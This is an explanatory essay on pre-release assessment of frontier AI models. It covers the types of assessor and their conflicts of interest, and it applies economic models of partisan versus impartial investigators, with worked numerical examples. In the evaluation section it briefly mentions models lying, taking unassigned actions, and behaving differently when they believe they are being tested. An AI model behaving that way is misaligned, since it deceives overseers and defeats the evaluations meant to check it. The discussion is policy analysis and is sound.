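# Partisan and impartial assessors in AI model release decisions: incentives, verifiable evidence and commitment

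## Who assesses an AI model before release?

Companies that build AI models usually test each new model before releasing it, and many also invite outsiders to test it. The results bear on the release decision, which is whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or withhold it. An assessor is a person or organisation that tests a model, or a developer's safety practices, and reports findings relevant to that decision. Some assessors gain if the model is released, some gain if it is withheld, and some have no stake in the outcome. Economists have long studied the general problem of a decision-maker who depends on investigators who may want a particular answer. In AI, the debate centres on frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

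### What an evaluation can find

An evaluator typically gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capabilities, such as finding a way into a computer network or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Assessors may also examine the company, including its safeguards and its procedures for deciding what is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring any of these things and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. "Assessment" covers both. They use "audit" for a systematic assessment in which a qualified party gathers evidence to assure others that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

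How much testers learn depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives them the whole system and lets them retrain it. Even with black-box access, testers learn more from a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability.

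Tests can miss a dangerous ability that a model has (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). False negatives are harder to notice, because a demonstration shows that an ability exists, whereas a failure to find it may mean only that the tester ran out of time or ideas. The worst result in an evaluation therefore sets only a lower bound on the harm the system could do. Testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

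If a model proves strong at hacking or biology, the developer may release it with safeguards that block the general public's requests in those areas. If the model lies or exceeds its instructions, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests comes before the decision. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed.

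It is less clear whether findings often stop a release. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that worrying results accompanied new releases without tangibly affecting them. He added that evaluators rarely recommended for or against release. The government tests show that a finding can change the model, but not that a developer would have held the model back if the fix had failed.

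### The kinds of assessor

Assessment starts with the developer's own staff. At member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement that work where appropriate. These employees know the system better than anyone outside, but the developer chooses and pays them, and their careers depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

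Some assessors are outside contractors whom the developer chooses and pays. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, generally asks its clients for a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, asks some firms to cover its costs and does other assessments for free, and it discloses in each public report which applies. A contractor stands to gain income now and a reputation that brings in more income later.

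Some non-profits refuse payment from AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) accepts no funding from them and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations, individuals and the UK institute support it, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. Developers do give it free tokens, the units in which they bill for the use of a model. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A non-profit of this kind has no fee to lose, but it can still lose access to models, and with it the work that its donors support.

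Government institutes are publicly funded, and developers do not appoint their staff. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) credits such bodies with independence, secure handling of information and access to classified material, but says they require substantial resources. Governments also have their own interests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links institutes from ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union, presents shared evaluation methods as a way to build trust and support confident adoption. An institute with that aim could favour release, and one that answers to security officials could favour caution, though the stated aim is not evidence that either has happened.

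By the end of 2025, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed the safety of each other's systems. A rival has technical skill that few other outsiders can match, but it may win customers if its report is damaging. Reciprocity probably restrains both companies, since either can answer a harsh report with one of its own, but it could equally make them too lenient.

Critics are self-appointed and include academics, campaign groups and projects such as the AI Safety Index, which grades developers' safety practices. Universities or donors usually pay them. Most rely on public information and public products, so they tend to publish their findings after a release, in time to inform the next one. Critics may gain attention, donations or progress towards a policy they favour.

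### How an interest enters

A partisan assessor gains from one particular decision, whatever the truth about the model. An impartial assessor gains only from a correct decision, or receives a reward that does not depend on the decision. The type of organisation does not determine whether an assessor is partisan or impartial, because an assessor can have a stake in the decision for several reasons, and more than one may apply.

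Fees are the most visible channel but a weak one on their own, because a fixed fee is the same whether the model passes or fails. Decision-based pay, a reward that depends on the decision, would make the assessor partisan. Apollo Research and SecureBio refuse pay that depends on their results, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for the same rule for every outside evaluator who works inside a frontier company.

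An assessor paid a fixed fee can still gain from a favourable finding if it hopes for repeat work. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an organisation that needs continuous demand from the companies it evaluates has a reason to produce favourable assessments. Assessors who take no money face a similar incentive if they need continued access to models. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, which may discourage findings or disclosures that would strain them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that dependence on a company's infrastructure creates such pressure even without explicit censorship. These arguments concern incentives and do not establish how far any assessor has softened a report.

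Equity is a more obvious stake, since a shareholder profits when a successful release raises the company's value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company under evaluation. Future jobs are harder to rule out, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations and an evaluator may expect to work for a developer one day, or may have recently left one. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. Evaluators may also have friends at AI companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its own people have close personal relationships with such staff.

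An assessor's other business with a developer can matter more than the assessment. NPR reported that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator while another part of Anthropic had an arrangement with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, which appeared days after that partnership became public, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture does not meet that condition if the arrangement counts as significant.

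Ideological or political commitments can make an assessor partisan without anyone paying them. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluation groups share funders with policy organisations that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so a political success for the policy organisations brings work to the evaluation groups. A commitment to safety does not in itself make an assessor partisan. An assessor who wants to prevent disasters gains when a developer withholds a dangerous model, which is the correct decision. The assessor is partisan if they also gain when a developer withholds a safe model, for instance because they want to slow the industry and any delay does so.

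An assessor can be partisan against release as easily as for it. Rivals have a commercial reason to oppose release, and some campaigners have a political one. Evaluators also compete for attention, and Leicht argues that frightening results attract the most. He adds that developers have used findings of dangerous capability to advertise their progress, because these findings also show that a model is capable. An assessor's interest depends on which decision would leave them better off, and the tone of their report is a poor guide to that.

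### Evidence, promises and the default

How much damage a partisan can do depends partly on what others can check. Verifiable evidence, which economists also call hard information, means findings that an assessor can hide but cannot fake, because others can check them. For example, if a tester saves a prompt that makes a model write working attack code, any other tester with the same version of the model can run it again. Unverifiable claims, or soft information, are reports that others cannot check, so the assessor can say anything. An example is a tester's statement that two weeks of diligent probing turned up nothing, if no record of the probing exists.

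Whether information is hard or soft depends on a person's access to it. A developer's log of its training runs may be hard information for an assessor inside the company but soft information for a newspaper reader. An assessor with hard information can still disclose it selectively, showing the favourable evidence and withholding the rest.

A commitment is a promise about pay, publication or the release rule that nobody can change once the results are known. A contract signed before testing that lets the assessor publish whatever it finds is a commitment if the developer cannot cancel it. SecureBio's rule that developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings has the same purpose.

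The burden of proof falls on the side that loses if nobody produces evidence. If a developer releases every model unless a test shows it to be dangerous, people who want to stop a release bear the burden. The burden shifts to the developer if it withholds every model until tests show it to be safe. A test that finds no danger leads to release under the first rule but may lead to refusal under the second.

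### Independence, impartiality and competence

Public discussion often conflates an assessor's independence, impartiality and competence. Independence depends on whether the assessor relies on the developer for money, access, work or permission to publish. Impartiality depends on the assessor's aims, and competence is the ability to assess the model accurately. Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. Adan and colleagues use "independent evaluation" more broadly, to include the technical capability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep doing so, although they stress that neither can replace freedom from undue influence.

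An assessor can be competent, independent or impartial without being all three. A rival laboratory may be competent and independent of the developer, yet want its model to fail. An employee on the developer's safety team depends entirely on the company but may still want only the right answer. A disinterested professor who has never tested frontier models could miss problems that either of them would catch. Competence and independence are also hard to find together in so small a field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

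### The developer's three roles

In most of the economic theory, the decision-maker (whoever can release or withhold the model) is impartial, like a judge who wants the correct verdict and lacks only the facts. In AI, the developer usually chooses the assessor, controls what the assessor may see and for how long, and then decides whether to release the model.

Participation is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers keep substantial leverage over the terms. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model over five business days before its release, but received only four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. Developers also select the embedded assessors of late 2026, who are outsiders working inside a company with access to its internal systems, documents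 or staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member.

A developer may want an assessor to find out whether its model is dangerous, because an accident would lose it money and damage its reputation. An accurate report is best for this. The developer may also want to reassure customers, investors and governments, and a favourable report is more useful for that than an accurate one, as long as people believe it. A judge who knows that an investigator is biased can allow for the bias. A developer that shares the bias has less reason to do so. Outsiders would like to allow for it, but they rarely see the contract or the findings left out of the published report.

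## Why might a partisan investigate more than an impartial assessor?

Someone who badly wants a particular decision may put more effort and money into finding evidence for it than an impartial assessor would. Economists have built a case for hiring interested parties on this basis. Chulyoung Kim's *Partisan Advocates* (2014) studies an uninformed decision-maker who takes expert advice before deciding. Kim finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy, where opposed partisans each gather evidence for one side. The paper builds on work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on decision-based pay. It adds contracts with evidence-based pay, which rewards the evidence an agent supplies whatever the decision.

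An adviser with a stake in a decision might investigate for less pay than one without. In the working paper *Producing and Manipulating Information*, Dur and Swank (2001) compare a private consultant, who cares only about pay and effort, with a political adviser, who cares about the policy itself. The policy maker has to compensate the consultant in full for the work, but the adviser benefits directly from a well-informed decision and so will put in effort without extra pay. By the same logic, a campaign group that wants a model withheld might test it for nothing, while a contractor such as Apollo Research asks for a market fee.

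A cheap assessor is worth hiring only if their evidence improves the decision. A later paper by Kim makes it possible to calculate when it does.

### A trial recast as a release decision

In *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, Kim (2015) compares two ways of bringing experts into a civil trial. Either the plaintiff and the defendant each decide whether to pay for an expert, or the judge decides and pays. The judge wants the right verdict, while each litigant wants to win whatever the truth is. An expert may find a piece of evidence or nothing, and the evidence is more often right than wrong. Litigants can hide what their experts find but cannot fake it. When a litigant presents no evidence, the judge cannot tell whether the litigant hid it, found none or never hired an expert.

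Kim does not discuss AI, but the same structure applies to a release decision. The developer corresponds to the defendant and wants the model released. An opponent, such as a rival company or a campaigner, corresponds to the plaintiff and wants it withheld. The judge corresponds to an impartial decision-maker who wants to release safe models and withhold unsafe ones. In practice the developer usually decides, so the closest match to the judge would be a regulator with the power to block releases.

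Kim works in algebra, so the following numbers are purely illustrative:

- The probability that the model is safe, before any test, is 0.6.
- A test yields evidence with probability 0.7 and otherwise yields nothing.
- Evidence points the right way with probability 0.8.

The impartial decision-maker values a correct decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Each partisan values winning at 1 and losing at 0. The cost of a test is measured in the same units, so a cost of 0.1 is a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

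Without a test, the impartial decision-maker releases the model because it is more likely to be safe than not. That decision is wrong with probability 0.4. One piece of evidence of danger would reverse the decision, because it would lower the probability that the model is safe from 0.6 to about 0.27. One piece of evidence of safety would raise it to about 0.86.

### What one test is worth

A test is useful to the impartial decision-maker only if it can change the decision. Since the model would go out anyway, only evidence of danger can do that. The model is unsafe and the evidence correctly shows danger with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model is safe and the evidence wrongly shows danger with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The true alarm prevents a mistake and the false alarm causes one, so the decision-maker subtracts the second from the first. Allowing for the chance that the test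 finds nothing, its value is

0.7 × (0.32 − 0.12) = 0.14.

Now suppose that the opponent bears the burden of proof, so that the model goes out unless the opponent produces evidence of danger. The opponent wins with a true alarm and wins just as surely with a false one. If only the opponent tests, the test is worth

0.7 × (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.308.

The two calculations differ only in the sign before 0.12, because misleading evidence makes an impartial party worse off but benefits a partisan. The partisan therefore has more to gain from investigating.

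A developer who bears the burden of proof has an even stronger reason to test. The model is not released unless the developer produces evidence of safety. The test provides that evidence if the model is safe and the test is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or if the model is unsafe and the test is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). The test is therefore worth 0.7 × (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.392 to the developer. This is more than it is worth to the opponent, because the model is probably safe and the test is therefore more likely to produce evidence that favours the developer.

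So if a test costs 0.2, a partisan with the burden of proof will buy one but the impartial decision-maker will not. Kim proves more generally that the highest cost at which a litigant with the burden of proof will consult an expert is always above the judge's.

Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as partisanship. If the opponent bears it and does not test, the developer gains nothing from testing, because the model is released anyway. If the opponent does test, the developer's own test is worth about 0.078, because it might produce evidence that cancels the opponent's. A developer who cared only about release would therefore have no reason to test first when models are released by default. Real developers do test, but they also fear accidents and want to reassure customers, motives that Kim's litigants lack.

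The comparison also assumes that a correct decision matters as much to the impartial party as winning does to the partisan. A regulator that valued correct decisions three times as highly would value the test at 0.42, more than either partisan does. A developer with billions in revenue at stake in a launch might value winning far more than an academic values being right. Kim's result isolates the effect of wanting one answer, and differences in stakes could strengthen or reverse it.

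Kim's article also reports that experts testified in 86% of the civil trials in a Californian sample from 1985 and 1986, whereas American judges have rarely used their power to appoint their own experts. This pattern fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because many judges said they were reluctant for a different reason from the one in Kim's analysis: they were concerned about interfering with the adversarial process.

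### How often the decision is wrong

More testing may not improve decisions if the tester hides some of the results. The example gives the following probabilities of each kind of mistake for a single test.

| Arrangement | Releasing an unsafe model | Withholding a safe model | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, release by default | 0.400 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Impartial decision-maker's test | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.26 |
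| Opponent's test, opponent bears the burden | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.26 |
| Developer's test, developer bears the burden | 0.056 | 0.264 | 0.32 |

The opponent's test is as good as the impartial one, even though the opponent hides any evidence of safety. Hiding it doesn't change the decision, because the decision-maker releases the model when the opponent stays silent, just as they would have after seeing the evidence.

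This equivalence holds only because there are two options. When an opponent stays silent, the decision-maker believes the model is safe with probability 0.75. After an honest report, that probability would have been 0.86 if the test had found evidence of safety, or 0.6 if it had found nothing. A decision-maker who could also release the model with restrictions might want full release at 0.86 and restrictions at 0.6, but could not tell from the opponent's silence which case applied. Kim leaves decisions with more than two options to future research.

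The developer's test leads to more errors in total than the impartial assessor's, although the test itself is identical. The results differ because of the 30% of models on which the test finds nothing. If an impartial decision-maker knew that the test had found nothing, they would release these models, because the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.6. But the decision-maker can't tell a developer who has found nothing from one who is hiding bad news, and so withholds the model. This lowers the chance of releasing an unsafe model by 0.12, from 0.176 to 0.056, but raises the chance of withholding a safe one by 0.18.

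Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Total error counts them equally, but many people would consider releasing a dangerous model far worse than losing a harmless one. The developer's test is the better option if an unsafe release is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. However, an impartial decision-maker who weighed the mistakes this way would also withhold untested models, and at any ratio between 1.5 and 6, its own single test would lead to the same decisions as the developer's. The extra safety comes from withholding untested models by default, which does not require a partisan tester. Above a ratio of 6, one favourable test is not enough to justify release.

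Kim makes a related point about criminal trials, where society minds convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty. If the difference is large enough, experts chosen by the parties can produce better verdicts than court-appointed experts, because when the parties choose, the prosecution loses whenever it has no evidence. Kim assumes the judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not. A judge who shared society's aversion to wrongful convictions would demand more proof, and the advantage would shrink or disappear.

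In Kim's analysis, the burden follows from what the decision-maker expects, not from any law. If the decision-maker expects the developer to have run a test, the developer's silence lowers the probability of safety from 0.6 to about 0.43, and the decision-maker withholds the model. Knowing this, the developer has good reason to test, so the expectation is correct. With the same numbers, an expectation that the opponent will test is just as self-sustaining. The theory does not determine which expectation will prevail, but a statute or a company policy could settle it by fixing the default in advance.

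### When tests are cheap enough to repeat

In Kim's model, the judge can consult up to two experts under one system, and each litigant can consult one under the other. The number of tests and the ranking of the two systems both depend on the cost of a test. The next table applies Kim's formulas to the example, with the burden of proof on the opponent.

| Cost of one test | Impartial decision-maker | Partisans |
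|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.058 | Two tests, error 0.202 | Both sides test, error 0.244 |
| 0.058 to 0.078 | One test, error 0.26 | Both sides test, error 0.244 |
| 0.078 to 0.14 | One test, error 0.26 | Opponent tests, error 0.26 |
| 0.14 to 0.308 | No test, error 0.40 | Opponent tests, error 0.26 |
| Above 0.308 | No test, error 0.40 | No test, error 0.40 |

The partisans' clearest advantage is between 0.14 and 0.308, where an impartial decision-maker would decide without evidence. Between 0.308 and 0.392, only a developer with the burden of proof would test, and the error would be 0.32.

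When both systems run two tests, the impartial system is always more accurate (Kim's Proposition 5). When both run one test, partisans can match the impartial system but never beat it (Proposition 4). With two tests, the partisan system is less accurate because it errs when the developer's test finds evidence of danger and the opponent's finds nothing. The developer hides its result, the opponent has nothing to show, and the model is released. An impartial decision-maker who had commissioned both tests would have seen the evidence and withheld the model.

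In the example this happens about 9% of the time, and roughly 73% of the models released this way are unsafe. Withholding them all would lower the error by 0.042, the whole gap between 0.244 and 0.202. The opponent does not help, because it can expose only the dangers that its own test finds. If both sides always found the same evidence, the developer would gain nothing by concealing it.

Partisans therefore have the advantage of producing tests that would not otherwise happen. Kim (2014), *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, reaches a similar trade-off. In the paper's model, advocates put more effort into gathering information than a judge does, and the judge also learns something when they disclose nothing. Communication is again the weakness, and when that problem is severe enough, the judge's own inquiry gives better results despite the lower effort.

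Tests also use up resources, so accuracy is not the only consideration. If a test costs 0.2, the opponent's test lowers the error by only 0.14. By the impartial decision-maker's own measure, the cost exceeds the benefit, so it was right not to buy the test. The economist Gordon Tullock criticised adversarial courts for duplicating effort and producing too much misleading information. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defended them because litigants take the initiative in finding the facts. Kim accepts that whether the litigants' extra investigation benefits society depends on how much that society values accuracy.

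The case for partisans is therefore strongest where the impartial party tests too little for a bad reason, such as a small budget or ignoring the harm an unsafe model would do to others. But charging developers for tests that an impartial body commissions would be a more direct remedy for a small budget. Kim notes that if litigants had to pay for the judge's experts and the judge ignored that cost, the judge would always consult two. In the release example, the error would then be 0.202, lower than under any of the partisan arrangements. Charging developers would not overcome a shortage of skilled testers or of access to the model, and in those cases the only party able and willing to test may be a partisan.

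### Disagreement as a motive

The partisans in Kim's analysis want to win regardless of the truth. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) show that an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals exactly can have a similar drive to investigate, just because the two expect different answers.

In this set-up, the right decision is a number that nobody knows, such as the appropriate strictness of a model's safeguards. An adviser and a decision-maker both want the decision to be as close to that number as possible, and each one's loss is the square of the distance. They begin with different estimates, and each knows the other's. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate, and more effort makes finding evidence more likely. The decision-maker cannot observe the effort or pay for it. The evidence is verifiable, but the adviser can withhold it.

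An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has two additional reasons to investigate. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik call the first the persuasion motive. The adviser thinks the decision-maker is mistaken and therefore expects the evidence, on average, to move the decision toward the adviser's own view. A like-minded adviser hopes only to make the decision more precise.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the uncertainty in each person's initial estimate has a variance of 1, a piece of evidence is equally noisy, and the adviser will report whatever they find. After seeing the evidence, the decision-maker will settle halfway between their initial estimate and the evidence. A like-minded adviser expects finding evidence to reduce the loss by 0.5. An adviser whose initial estimate is one unit away from the decision-maker's expects a reduction of 1.25, and an adviser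 two units away expects a reduction of 3.5.

The other motive is to avoid what Che and Kartik call prejudice. If a decision-maker knows that the adviser tends to withhold unwelcome evidence, they will move away from the adviser's opinion when the adviser reports no evidence. The adviser therefore investigates harder to avoid having no evidence to report.

The drawback of a partisan adviser is that they may withhold evidence. Evidence is rarely conclusive, so two people with different starting beliefs will draw different conclusions from the same test. An adviser who believes that a model is dangerous may sincerely regard a reassuring result as a fluke and withhold it for fear that the decision-maker will give it too much weight. If all advisers investigated equally hard, the decision-maker would do best with a like-minded one.

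Che and Kartik find that when advisers choose how much effort to make, the decision-maker should pick one whose opinion differs at least slightly from their own. A small disagreement leads the adviser to withhold a negligible amount, and the additional effort is large by comparison. This supports some disagreement, but not choosing the most extreme adviser available. Every adviser in the analysis is equally able, so the benefit comes entirely from motivation and does not depend on the common claim that diverse groups have better ideas.

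A difference in preferences motivates investigation less than a difference in beliefs does. An adviser who wants stricter safeguards than the decision-maker, but shares the decision-maker's beliefs about the facts, has no reason to expect evidence to make the decision stricter. The fear of prejudice remains, but the persuasion motive does not, so a slight difference in preferences may bring no net benefit. A preference helps when it aligns with the adviser's beliefs. Someone who wants a model withheld and is convinced that tests will show it to be dangerous will work harder than someone who wants it withheld but suspects that it is safe.

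An assessor who expects to find danger but wants only the correct decision is still impartial. Che and Kartik's argument therefore supports appointing sceptics, which is a much less drastic step than appointing people who profit when a release is refused. Such sceptics can supply some of the extra effort that Kim attributes to partisanship. However, even a well-meaning sceptic may disclose evidence selectively.

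Both motives also require the assessor and the decision-maker to be separate. Che and Kartik find that handing the decision to the adviser can reduce the adviser's effort, because someone who decides alone has nobody to persuade and no adverse inference to fear. A developer's safety team that had the final say on release would lose both motives, although it would gain the power to act on what it found.

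The assessor's findings must also be able to change the decision. If Leicht is right that evaluations rarely affected releases around 2024, evaluators then had little reason to work hard for the sake of influence. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) examines how the decision rule itself can motivate advisers. In its model, two advisers care about the consequences of a decision, and the decision-maker can neither pay them nor be certain how accurate their information is. The best rule makes the decision extremely sensitive to the information the two provide together. A release rule that responded strongly to test results could likewise draw more effort from assessors, but it would sometimes overreact to poor evidence.

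### When nobody can check the claims

The partisans in Kim's model and the advisers in Che and Kartik's all produce verifiable evidence. Without it, an impartial assessor can have more reason to investigate than a partisan. Suppose the opponent in the release example can assert that the model is dangerous, and nobody can check the claim. The opponent will make that claim whatever a test finds, so the test's value to the opponent falls from 0.308 to zero. Kim acknowledges that a litigant who wants only to win would never consult an expert under these conditions. An impartial assessor still wants to know whether the model is dangerous. If the decision-maker recognises the assessor as impartial and believes the report, the test keeps its value of 0.14 to the assessor.

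Dur and Swank (2005), in *Producing and manipulating information*, study advisers who care about the facts but lean towards one option. They find that unbiased advisers put in the most effort, the opposite of what Kim finds with verifiable evidence. In the 2001 version, a policy maker must either implement a project or keep the status quo, and an adviser investigates and then recommends one or the other. More effort makes the information behind the recommendation more likely to be accurate, but the policy maker sees only the recommendation, not the effort or the information.

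An assessor with a strong leaning will probably make the same recommendation whatever the evidence, so they gain little from investigating. In the release example, an assessor who considers an unsafe release more than six times as bad as a needless refusal would recommend refusal even after a favourable test. One who considers a needless refusal more than about 2.7 times as bad as an unsafe release would recommend release even after an unfavourable test, so neither has any reason to run it. An assessor who weighs the two mistakes equally will follow the result, and so has a reason to run the test.

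The contrast with Che and Kartik depends on whether the adviser can show evidence or only make a recommendation. Convincing proof can change the mind of someone who disagrees, and that prospect makes the search worthwhile. If the adviser can only make a recommendation, working harder adds no persuasive power, because the decision-maker cannot tell a careful recommendation from a careless one. In AI, a partisan might therefore work hard to find a prompt that reliably produces attack code, but put hardly any effort into two weeks of probing that leaves no record.

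Dur and Swank also consider paying for accuracy instead of relying on the adviser's interest in the policy. In the 2001 version, the consultant's fee depends on the recommendation and, if the project goes ahead, on how well it turns out. A consultant who is indifferent to financial risk then makes as much effort as the policy maker would have chosen and gives honest advice. Paying AI testers this way would be awkward because the harm from a released model may take years to appear and may be hard to trace. Nobody could show that an assessor was wrong to recommend refusal, because nobody would observe what the withheld model would have done. Risk-averse consultants would also demand extra pay for accepting an uncertain fee.

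Even when advice can't be verified, Dur and Swank find that a policy maker who already leans one way does best with an adviser whose preferences are less extreme than the policy maker's own, rather than a like-minded one. Manipulation disappears only if the two have the same preferences, but the adviser makes the most effort if they lean towards neither option, so the policy maker has to compromise. For a developer that leans towards release, this would mean an assessor who is less keen on release than the developer is, but who does not oppose it on principle.

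## Are two opposed partisans better than one assessor?

A decision-maker who relies on a single partisan may hear only one side, so courts also hear a second partisan who wants the opposite result. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that if investigators can be rewarded only according to the decision, hiring two people to make the case for one side each costs less than hiring one to investigate both. This is because a single investigator who finds good evidence on both sides may earn nothing for it.

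### How two findings cancel

The argument needs three possible decisions, which for an AI model could be full release, release with restrictions, and refusal. The decision-maker chooses restricted release, the status quo, if there is no evidence or evidence on both sides. Evidence only for release, such as a trial in which the model helped doctors catch errors, leads to full release. Evidence only against release, such as a prompt that reliably produces attack code, leads to refusal.

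Searching for either kind of evidence takes an investigator effort K and succeeds with probability x. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and splits x into the probability that the evidence exists and the probability that a search finds it if it does. Nobody can fake or hide evidence. The decision-maker can read the evidence, but the contract can tie payments only to the decision, perhaps because nobody can specify in advance what evidence would count. Payments cannot be negative, and investigators care only about pay and effort.

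Suppose the decision-maker hires two advocates. The advocate for release earns a wage w only if the model gets a full release. For that to happen, this advocate must find evidence and the other must find none, which has probability x(1 − x). The advocate will search if x(1 − x)w is at least K, so the lowest wage that works is

K / [x(1 − x)].

The same wage works for the advocate against release. Beniers and colleagues derive the same figure for the advocate who searches first in their version.

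Now suppose that one assessor does both searches and earns w whenever the decision leaves the status quo, in either direction. One search brings an expected xw − K. Two searches bring 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, because exactly one of them must succeed. The second search earns the wage if the first search failed, but forfeits it if the first succeeded. It is worth doing only if x(1 − 2x)w is at least K, so the lowest wage is

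K / [x(1 − 2x)].

With x = 0.3 and K = 1, each advocate needs a wage of about 4.76 and receives it 21% of the time. Expected pay is 1 each, or 2 together, which just covers their effort. The single assessor needs a wage of about 8.33 and receives it 42% of the time, so expected pay is 3.5. Economists call the extra 1.5 a rent, meaning pay beyond what covers the assessor's effort.

The gap widens as searches become more likely to succeed.

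| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, two advocates | Expected pay, one assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 or more | 2 | No wage is enough |

When x is at least one half, a second search is at least as likely to lose the assessor the reward as to earn it. Also paying the assessor for restricted release doesn't help, because the assessor could then collect that payment without searching.

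### What kind of assessor the advocates beat

The single investigator in this comparison, whom economists call nonpartisan, is not impartial, because they gain from full release and from refusal but lose out whenever restricted release is the right answer. Someone who wanted the correct decision would value the second finding, because it could stop a dangerous model from being released without restrictions. The result therefore shows that two advocates cost less than one person paid for decisive results, but not that they cost less than one person who wants to get the answer right.

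The result also depends on the contract. If the decision-maker could pay for evidence directly, a single assessor would do both searches for K/x per finding. In the example, this is 3.33 per finding and an expected total of 2, the same as the advocates cost. Such a contract suits some findings about AI models. For example, a company can offer a bounty for any prompt that defeats a named safeguard, much as software firms pay people who report security flaws. It is harder to reward a careful search that finds nothing. Kim finds partisans cheaper in a setting that includes evidence-based pay, so the case for them does not rest entirely on contracts without it.

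A single assessor who can hide one of two conflicting findings still earns the reward when both searches succeed, so the wage falls to 4.76, the same as an advocate's, and expected pay falls from 3.5 to about 2.43. But in the 9% of cases where both searches succeed, the decision-maker sees only one result and chooses full release or refusal when restrictions would have been right. Concealment by advocates causes a different error. If the advocate for release comes across a danger and hides it, and the opponent finds nothing, the model may get a restricted release when it should not be released at all.

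Restricted release must also be the best response to both conflicting evidence and no evidence, which is doubtful for AI. A developer who knows that a model helps doctors but can also write attack code could give hospitals access and block hacking requests. Without knowing either fact, the developer could not design those restrictions. The two findings cancel out only if the developer's options are too crude to use both.

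Nobody is likely to hire advocates on these terms. Apollo Research, SecureBio and the AI Evaluator Forum all reject pay that depends on the result. Advocates in release decisions would more plausibly be parties who already have a stake, such as the developer and a rival or campaigner. A stake can motivate an advocate better than a wage. Suppose a developer gains as much from moving from refusal to restricted release as from restricted to full release. The developer then benefits from finding evidence even if the critic has found a danger, because the evidence prevents a refusal. In the example, the developer would search if each step were worth at least 3.33, whereas a hired advocate would need a wage of at least 4.76.

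### Letting the two sides take turns

Beniers and colleagues divide the time for investigation into two periods, so one side's early findings can affect whether the other carries on. If the critic finds a danger in the first period, full release is no longer possible, and an advocate paid only for full release will stop work. To keep the advocate searching, the decision-maker must also pay it when release is restricted. But release is also restricted when neither side finds anything, so an advocate who does no work can still collect this payment, and the advocate's total pay has to rise to make effort worthwhile.

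To see how much this costs, suppose that evidence for each side exists with probability 0.6 and that a search finds existing evidence half the time. A first search succeeds with probability 0.3, as before. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, and a second search succeeds with probability about 0.21. The formulas in *Sequential Advocacy* give the following results when each search costs 1.

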